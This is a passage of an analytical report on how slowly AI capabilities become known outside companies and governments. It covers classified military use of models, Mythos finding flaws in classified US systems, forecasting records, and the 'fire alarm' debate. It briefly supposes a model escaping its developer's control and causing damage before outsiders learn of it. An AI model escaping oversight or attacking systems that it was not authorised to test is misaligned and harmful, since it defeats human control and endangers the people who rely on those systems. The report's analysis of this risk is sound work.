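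The model itself was not secret. OpenAI had started selling o3 in April 2025, a month before the briefcases arrived. When the laboratory announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3, its weapons scientists had better data than the public but an older model, because OpenAI had released o3's successor, GPT-5, three weeks earlier. An isolated network can easily fall behind like this, because someone has to carry in and approve each new model.

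Companies can also supply a model through contractors. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks under a 2024 deal in which the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business provided the secure systems that ran it (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). Until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Claude was one of very few language models approved for those networks.

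These systems usually keep the secrets outside the model, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst working on Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, for example, software searches a library of classified reports that the analyst has permission to read. It gives the question and the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The system can then delete the whole exchange, so that nothing secret enters the weights. If the same analyst asks about spies in China, the model cannot reveal secrets about them, because the library contains nothing on the subject and the model was not trained on those secrets.

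Training a model on the secrets themselves would be riskier, because any user might then be able to extract any of them with the right question. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs one of the companies that build these libraries, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window". The Pentagon has reportedly discussed such training. If it goes ahead, the adapted weights would be classified, and the company that supplied the original model might not be able to inspect them.

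GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's most widely used AI system, is much less secret. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025, and it soon had more than a million users but handled only unclassified work. An official told German that the department wanted AI tools at every level of classification, but would not say when.

### What stays hidden

Los Alamos told the public which model it had, which computer ran the model and roughly what it was for. In January 2026 it let a Vox reporter into the computer room, but officials would not let the reporter question the model. Outsiders can't find out which files scientists give the model, how they have adapted it, or whether its suggestions have ever been wrong in a way that mattered.

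OpenAI probably doesn't see much of how the military uses its models either. On an isolated network, it cannot monitor conversations for misuse the way it can on its own servers. It promised to review nuclear uses carefully and selectively, with advice from its researchers who have security clearances. Those researchers may learn a good deal, but they could not publish it.

In combat, a model's name tends to become public while its role stays secret. American forces reportedly used Claude as they began operations in Iran, less than 24 hours after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk. The press could name the model but not show which targets it had helped to choose, if any, or how much officers relied on it. Similarly, Israel's targeting systems in Gaza helped raise the number of targets identified from 50 a year to 100 a day, according to Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military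 Academy, but outsiders still dispute how accurate the systems were.

Sullivan argues that failures of military AI stay hidden because the usual ways of discovering them do not work. If a chatbot invents a court case, a judge notices, and if a hiring tool discriminates, applicants can sue. A failed military system may leave only classified records, and the government can ask a court to exclude evidence as a state secret. The military itself may not recognise the failure. Military researchers found that misidentified targets caused about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012. An officer who wrongly believes a strike hit the right people will record the AI's advice as correct.

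The Pentagon keeps some of its AI plans secret, as well as results. Its AI strategy has classified annexes on what it calls special initiatives. In the public part, the Pentagon is frank about its priorities and tells officials to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Outsiders can therefore see how much risk the Pentagon is willing to take, but they can't see the programmes in which it takes the most.

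A military's use of a model is therefore much easier to hide than the model itself. Tests on a company's public version may give a fair idea of the general ability available to a military, but they provide very little information about how well the same model performs with secret data or what happens when it fails.

### How a test on classified systems became public

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing on another subject that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He made the remark in passing and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026), published the same day, covered the hearing as a story about competition with China.

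The claim spread over the following days, but no government agency had publicly confirmed it when IBTimes UK published *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. On 23 June, an American official told the Associated Press anonymously that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. SecurityWeek carried the AP story in full as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

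The official's version was milder than Warner's. The official said that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Finding a weakness means spotting a mistake that might let an intruder in. To exploit it, an attacker has to turn the mistake into a working attack and get past any other defences. Warner may have blurred this difference when repeating what Rudd had said. But the official's careful wording left open whether Mythos had exploited some of the weaknesses later.

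The two accounts make it very likely that the tests took place and that Mythos found real problems quickly, but they don't show how serious the problems were. Neither Warner nor the official said which systems the agencies had tested, what "almost all" was a share of, whether the testers had given Mythos source code or a login that a foreign hacker would lack, or whether the agencies had fixed the flaws. An outsider would need those details to judge how dangerous the same model would be in an enemy's hands.

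If the tests began after Project Glasswing started in April, the public heard about them within roughly two months. That is quick for the result of a secret military test, and it depended on a legislator's willingness to talk. The American constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, so Warner could say things in a hearing that might have got an NSA employee fired or prosecuted. The anonymous official may have spoken partly because Warner's version was already public and sounded alarming.

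### An order that customers could see

That same month the Trump administration directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just widely released Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos. The directive came ten days after the president signed an executive order on voluntary vetting of new models. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. It probably had no quick way to check the nationality of all its users, and many American businesses employ foreigners.

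The order about foreigners therefore cut off Americans too, and it became news. Anthropic said publicly that the security concern behind the order did not justify it. More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift it. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. Many of them had an interest in the outcome because they used such models in their work, but they also had direct experience of competing models, so their comparison is worth more than most outside opinions. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

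The government could hardly have kept this directive secret, because it applied to a product that people were using. If the order had applied to an unreleased model, no customers would have lost access. Probably only the company's staff and any evaluators working there would have noticed, and the government might have forbidden them to disclose it.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Some government advisers have wanted the government to do much more than restrict companies. In November 2024 the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) opened with a proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people in every area of thought and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners approved the whole report unanimously, according to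 *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

The proposal was less like the original Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign large multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, not to set up a secret laboratory under a general. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others. The proposal mentioned neither secrecy nor safety, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* points out that the commission offered no specific funding plan.

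A DX rating would make such a project easier to detect. Buyers have to tell suppliers that an order has priority, so makers of chips, transformers and cooling equipment would learn that the government was building something large and urgent, though they might not learn what the models could do.

Supporters argued mainly that the first country to build AGI could change the balance of power. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, pointed to China's rapid progress. Security is another argument for a state project. Companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach RAND's highest security level, and a single government-run site might get there sooner than several competing companies could. But it would also put the most valuable weights and methods in one place, where a well-placed spy, like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, could do more damage.

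The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (2026), an opinion article, objects that AI improves gradually, whereas a country either has an atomic bomb or doesn't, so no single AI threshold gives anyone a decisive or permanent advantage. The article puts America's lead over China at only two or three months, while Amodei estimates six to twelve. It also argues that the economic benefits will go to whoever spreads AI through the economy fastest.

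If AI systems take over most AI research, a country with a three-month lead might use it to get further ahead, and a threshold would matter after all. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes this more plausible than it was in 2024. But if progress sped up similarly at several companies, or in China, the leader would be no further ahead in months than before. If a lead can grow quickly, the case for a state project is stronger, but the project's potential mistakes are also more dangerous.

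The AI Futures Project argues that hiding the best systems would leave fewer people able to notice that a model was unsafe. Dividing the work into compartments would make this worse, since researchers who saw only part of it could miss a problem that only showed up in the whole. A state project would not have to be secret, but Sullivan's account of military AI gives reason to expect that it would be.

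Some people at Los Alamos are also sceptical. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that it was a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race. Lang preferred to follow the Manhattan Project's example of giving scientists from many fields a common goal. Lang's deputy, Geoff Fairchild, noted that governments could control uranium and plutonium supplies and that few people understood the early work on nuclear energy, whereas much AI research happens in the open.

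Congress has not publicly funded the project. In February 2025 two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still explaining the idea in an interview with Axios (2025). That November, the commission's technology recommendations focused on quantum computing, biotechnology and tighter control of advanced chips. A recommendation on technological competition with China appeared only in a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether it concerned AGI. Schriver and Kuiken now lead the commission, and the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to weights.

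When the White House announced the more modest Genesis Mission in late 2025, it called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by using AI at the national laboratories. Its initial budget was $320 million, about as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest every four hours in 2026.

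## What the public and experts know about AI capabilities

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its amended prospectus that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. Anyone could read the prospectus from that day, but we can't infer from this how many people knew what it said, or how many of them expected others to know.

### Published, known and commonly known

Many people can know a published fact without realising that others know it. Philosophers and economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The disclosure lag ends when outsiders learn of a capability, but people who need each other's help to respond may have to wait until it is common knowledge.

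Suppose two AI companies each learn that their next models may be dangerous. Count carrying on as zero. A company gains 4 if both slow down, and loses 6 if it slows down alone and the other takes its customers. If p is the chance that the other company slows down, slowing down pays only when

4p − 6(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.6

A company could be certain of the danger and still carry on because it sees only a 50% chance (an illustrative figure) that its rival will slow down. The rival may be just as worried and reason the same way. A public warning that each knows the other has read could raise both companies' estimates, while two private briefings with the same content might not. Legislators face the same problem when they would back an unpopular law only if enough colleagues joined them.

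People who can act alone do not need common knowledge. A bank that hears that AI is good at finding security flaws can fix its own software whether or not other banks have heard.

### What surveys have found

In August 2026 Anthropic compared its staff's expectations about AI with those of American adults. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff between 9 and 12 August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Anthropic published the results in October as *The AI Expectations Gap*. TecnoAndroid's Italian report, *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, gives more detail.

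| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would? | About 25% say yes | About 25% say yes |
| Will it be able to do research on its own by 2027? | About 90% say yes | 38% say yes |
| Will it be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% say yes | 39% say yes |
| How much of your own work could AI do by 2030? | 75% on average | 28% on average, among workers |
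| Will AI never manage a given task? | At most 2% say never | 19% to 40% say never, depending on the task |

The two groups almost agree about the present but disagree about how fast AI will improve. TecnoAndroid argues that access to better models can't explain this disagreement, because it should also have affected judgements of the present. But staff may have answered the question about the present with released models in mind. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese account of the survey, reports that staff often try unreleased models. Someone who has watched several internal models improve in a year knows more about the speed of progress than someone who has used only the public versions.

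Anthropic's staff also have reasons other than evidence to be optimistic about AI. Their company sells it, many of them own shares in the company, and people who expect little from AI seldom apply to work there.

Using AI seems to account for some of the difference. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of Americans who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. The gap between regular users and non-users is less than half the gap between non-users and staff. Even that may overstate the effect of using AI, because people who already expect a lot from it are more likely to use it.

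Public expectations can also change quickly. In a September Morning Consult survey of 7,613 adults, 44% thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about two points. In September, OpenAI also announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The news may have contributed to the rise, but Morning Consult did not ask people why they held their views.

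Polls that AI companies did not commission mostly measure how much people use AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a 2025 YouGov poll in which 56% of American adults used AI tools but only 28% did so at least once a week. Most Americans therefore had little regular experience to help them judge whether AI was improving.

The wording of a question also affects how well informed people appear. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025, about 75% rated AI at least as good as humans at research (The Decoder, *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*). But in the August survey, only about a quarter thought AI could carry out a scientific study. Many YouGov respondents probably took "research" to mean looking things up.

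Experts expect slower progress than Anthropic's staff do. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

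The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters said 80% and 2047. It is easy to misread the year 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Combining the two answers gives roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050

and, since experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039, about 20% by then. These figures are only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.

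The panel expected AGI late, but a few weeks later its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

All these surveys ended before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, so they cannot show how many people know about it. Indirect evidence suggests that few do. As Zinner noted, Anthropic seems to have announced it only in the prospectus. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) appeared after the amended prospectus and describes the alarm over Anthropic's progress in some detail, but it does not mention the threshold.

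### How forecasts have fared

Forecasts test people's understanding more strictly than opinion polls do, because they can be checked against events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

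| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
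| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were the least accurate. The researchers in the last row had all published at leading AI conferences, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027.

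*AI 2027* turned out to be one of the more accurate forecasts, though many people dismissed it as science fiction when it appeared in April 2025. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

This record is limited evidence because Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several depend on the same underlying improvement in AI, so they are not independent mistakes. Some forecasters also overestimated progress. In 2025, many predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to nearly 90% by the end of the year, but it reached only about 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds most of their reasons sound and the result slightly puzzling. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

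Company leaders' relatively good record could mean that inside information helps, or it could mean that they always predict fast progress and progress happened to be fast. Eighteen months is too short to tell which.

### Missing information and misread information

Forecasters can go wrong because companies have hidden something or because the forecasters misjudge what is already public. More disclosure would help only with the first kind of mistake.

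Todd's own mistakes were mostly of the second kind. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can rise. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects it to gain another 2 points every six months will predict a score of 10% at the two-year mark, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. By the end of 2025 Todd had used public information to correct for both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

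One of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions shows both kinds of error at work. In spring 2026 it asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and 255 days remained. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate as the 50% one, METR's doubling times of about seven months (213 days), from 2025, or 131 days, from January 2026, would imply

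1.5 × 2^(255/213) ≈ 3.4 hours or 1.5 × 2^(255/131) ≈ 5.8 hours

The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, almost exactly what the older trend implied. Todd, a member of the same panel, predicted about 6. The panel may have reached its answer without using that trend, but the faster estimate had been public for three months.

The forecasters could read that Anthropic had a much stronger model, Mythos, but METR did not publish its score until 8 May, near the end of the survey. That score, 3 hours and 6 minutes, raised the record most of the way to the panel's forecast for the end of the year.

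METR's November report on Anthropic shocked some people. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have changed their minds months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the acceleration themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to a post by Mowshowitz on thezvi, although Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in September.

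This is fair about the numbers, but a company about to sell shares has an interest in reporting fast progress. Readers who expected Anthropic to publish an impressive figure, whether or not it was true, had little reason to react when it did. METR's confirmation was stronger evidence for them, even though its estimate was not much higher than Anthropic's latest.

### Progress that ordinary users cannot see

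Most people judge AI by the products they use, which can be a poor guide to the frontier. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) pointed out that METR's measured time horizon had grown about fourfold in a year, from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes, while much of the public debate was about whether progress had slowed. OpenAI was reportedly finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Older models could already suggest a film or answer a simple factual question, and the biggest improvements were in programming tools that most people, including most journalists and policymakers, never used.

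The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 supports this argument. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the model was exactly on trend by the usual measures, but the public saw it as a flop. Even specialists struggled to judge what AI could do. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin, a podcast presenter, had meanwhile been preparing a video on why experts had become more sceptical about AI, and released it just as many of them were changing their minds.

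These examples also show that a hidden improvement can quickly become obvious once people have a use for it. Tens of thousands of programmers noticed Claude Opus 4.5 within weeks of its release, and a later product brought agents to millions of people who do not write code. In the August survey, Americans and Anthropic's staff gave similar answers about what AI could already do, which is further evidence that the public has not fallen far behind.

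Ordinary users may also judge AI by its effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but finds this hard to reconcile with the lack of visible growth, job losses or changes in daily life. Someone who sees no such changes could reasonably conclude that AI matters less than its developers say. But their absence doesn't show that AI's abilities have stopped improving, because companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

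### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2017 that there would be no unmistakable sign that AGI was close.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three students neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

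If three students had each decided independently, at least one of them would have reacted in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of the groups, not in three groups out of eight. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same, and so all of them see calm faces.

A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky expected the evidence about AGI to resemble the smoke, with no agreed signal to make it socially acceptable to react.

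The essay's other main argument is that important inventions have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to scientists working on them, so people who wait for experts to agree may wait too long. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's warning that those who wait will not act "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case". In a MetaFilter discussion of *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one commenter replied that AI had the opposite record, since people had been calling it ten years away for decades. Both patterns are real, and a forecaster cannot tell from them which one applies this time.

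Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). Grace doubted that embarrassment was the main reason the students stayed put. They may have taken each other's calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless, in which case they lacked information more than permission to leave. Grace also argued that real fire alarms work in several ways at once, and that groups can act on a danger without a single decisive signal. The absence of an alarm for AGI would then be a weaker reason to expect inaction.

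Another reply, from a reader of the essay, was that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. With capability thresholds, companies try to prepare in a similar way by deciding in advance what the signal is and how they will respond. But the signal only works if people notice it. When METR published its report, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Anthropic then confirmed this in a document written for investors.

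### Reactions to Mythos and the METR report

The Mythos announcement in April 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic that November came close enough to an alarm to test these arguments.

The first to act after the Mythos announcement were those who did not need common knowledge, because they could act alone. Anthropic's chosen partners used the model to look for flaws, and in June the American government restricted foreigners' access to two newer models.

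Slowing AI development requires much more coordination. By early July more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of progress. Such a statement can create common knowledge, because each signatory can see how many colleagues agree. A call for the means to control the pace is also easier to support than a call for an immediate slowdown.

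Expert opinion on AI's future importance changed only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement and repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. On a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed. About three-quarters of all repeat respondents stayed within a point of their earlier forecast. Some of the change probably came before Mythos, since the surveys were nine months apart.

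The METR report influenced far fewer people, but changed their views much more. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his forecast for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion. Less than a year earlier, the project had pushed its forecasts back to the early 2030s for fully automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

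These reactions are not independent, because the people involved belong to a small community and read each other's work. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Even in this community, most people thought the worst outcomes were more likely to be years away than months.

The AI Futures Project now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a similar milestone in the spring, and their answers implied about a 20% chance by 2039. The experts answered before METR's report, and they were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it arrived. These two differences are too small to explain most of the gap between the forecasts.

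Other readers of the METR report changed their minds very little. One sceptic complained that, after the redactions, it was "missing too much". OpenAI then published richer data on its own research and, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete in real work grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Everyone in this debate knew about the METR report and knew that the others had read it, but they disagreed about what it meant, so they had no common knowledge of a danger.

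The specialists' response fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Those who changed their minds said so openly and strongly, which suggests that embarrassment was not holding them back, and the sceptics asked for better evidence. Yudkowsky's argument fits the general public better. The report came out in a week when the midterm elections dominated the news, and it gave an ambiguous estimate with most of the evidence removed, so it was closer to a hint of danger than to a clear warning.

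It is harder to find anyone who acted because of the METR report. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Christiano all called for a pause or a slower pace, but none of them can impose one. Anthropic postponed its next training run until January, but it had already disclosed a delay in October, before the report came out, so the postponement may not have been a response.

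## From scattered signals to early warning

Early warning is the time people have left to act when they learn of a danger. Counting from the day a capability first exists,

time left = time until it causes harm − disclosure lag

How much time outsiders need depends on what they have to do. A bank might repair its software in a few weeks, but New York's law on frontier AI, which the legislature passed in June 2025, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

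The time available depends on the kind of harm. Criminals who need a model they can download would have to wait for an open-weight one, which typically arrives four to ten months after the closed model it matches. A model that escaped its developer's control could do damage on its first day of internal use, before any outsider had heard of it.

### What a disclosure lag hides

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, were doubling about every 3.6 months. During a disclosure lag they grow by a factor of

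2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Disclosure lag | Doubling every 7 months (the older trend) | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 8 times |

A six-month lag therefore hides almost twice as much growth as it did on the older trend, even if companies are no more secretive than before.

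The same calculation shows how a lag shortens the warning. Suppose a government wants to be ready before any model can do a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours. The best public model can do 27 hours, so the public trend would reach 160 in a little over nine months. The government has about six months if the best internal model is three months ahead of the public one, and about a week if the internal model is nine months ahead.

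These calculations assume that internal models improve at the same rate as public ones and that the lag stays constant. The first assumption already looks doubtful for Anthropic because, as thezvi noted, its acceleration is hard to see in its public models alone. If internal horizons were doubling every three months, a nine-month lag would hide eightfold growth, and a forecaster who relied on the public trend would underestimate internal progress.

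### Adding up weak signals

Outsiders seldom get one decisive piece of evidence, so they have to combine several weak ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has an undisclosed model past some dangerous threshold. A newspaper then reports that staff are worried about an unreleased model, and the company stops publishing in a field it used to lead. The analyst judges that the report is four times as likely if the model exists as if it doesn't, and that the halt in publishing is three times as likely.

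Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies the odds by each of these ratios. A chance of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so

1/19 × 4 × 3 = 12/19, or a probability of 12/31 ≈ 39%

This is right only if the two signals are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more likely except through the hidden model itself. If the second signal had been another newspaper quoting the same employees, it would have added nothing:

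1/19 × 4 = 4/19, or a probability of 4/23 ≈ 17%

Most real cases fall in between. If the company had stopped publishing partly because of the newspaper story, its silence might multiply the odds by only 1.5, bringing the probability to 24%.

The difference between 17% and 39% can change what a government should do. A precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking when the chance of the danger exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss. An inspection that costs 1% of the loss is therefore worth ordering at either figure, but a long halt to training that costs 25% of the loss is worth ordering only at 39%.

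An absence of bad news is also evidence, but only if the source would have spoken up. Suppose an evaluator inside the company reports nothing unusual. If evaluators miss half of all hidden models, and raise a false alarm one time in ten when there is none, the report multiplies the odds of a hidden model by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, which lowers the estimated probability from 39% to 26%. If the company could suppress four out of five real alarms, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.9, and the estimate would stay at 39%.

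Signals about AI companies are often less independent than they look. The speed-up estimates in two of Anthropic's system cards and in METR's report all rest mainly on Anthropic's own test scores, so they are not three independent confirmations. Satellite images, an employee's account and a break-in at another company are much more independent of one another, though none of them reveals much about a particular model's abilities.

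### Past warnings that failed

Intelligence agencies have made both kinds of mistake with secret weapons, missing real programmes and warning of ones that did not exist.

In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the agency's most probable date. Its analysts did have evidence. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem, later described a December 1946 report that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making half a tonne of calcium metal a day and sending it east. Calcium can be used to produce uranium metal, so this was a good sign of a large programme, but analysts could not tell from it when the first bomb would be ready. They also underestimated how much uranium ore the Soviet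 Union could find.

Detection worked far better than forecasting. On 3 September, five days after the test, an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. But a government can hold decisive evidence while some of its own analysts work without it. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave the old forecast, although Air Force scientists had been studying the dust for more than two weeks.

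The opposite mistake had helped start the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that warned Roosevelt a uranium bomb might be possible and mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. German scientists were working on uranium, and they wanted heavy water from a plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943. But by 1942 the German army had given up on having a bomb ready during the war, and the heavy water was for an experimental reactor that never sustained a chain reaction. British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large-scale project. American officials remained worried until that November, when a scientific mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left because the German threat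 had gone.

Outsiders made both errors about Iraq within twelve years. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly with an electromagnetic method that the Manhattan Project had used and most countries had long since abandoned. The International Atomic Energy Agency had regularly inspected declared material at Tuwaitha, the nuclear complex where some of the secret work took place. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion and concluded in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

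Much of the 2002 case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile laboratories. American intelligence circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said. If an analyst had started with a 5% probability that the case was true and tripled the odds after each of just ten reports, the probability would have risen to 99.97%. No analyst did this calculation, but many reports from one source can have much the same effect on their readers.

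In all these cases except Iraq in 2002, outsiders were right, or could have been, that a programme existed, but they misjudged how far it had got. People watching AI companies have an advantage because every released model gives them a chance to correct their estimates. Before 1949, American analysts had no earlier Soviet bomb to learn from. That advantage would disappear if companies stopped releasing models close to their best.

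### What companies must report today

Laws could replace some of this guesswork with regular reports. The four main sets of rules differ in how they treat a model that a company uses but does not release.

| Rule | Does it cover internal models? | Who is told | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
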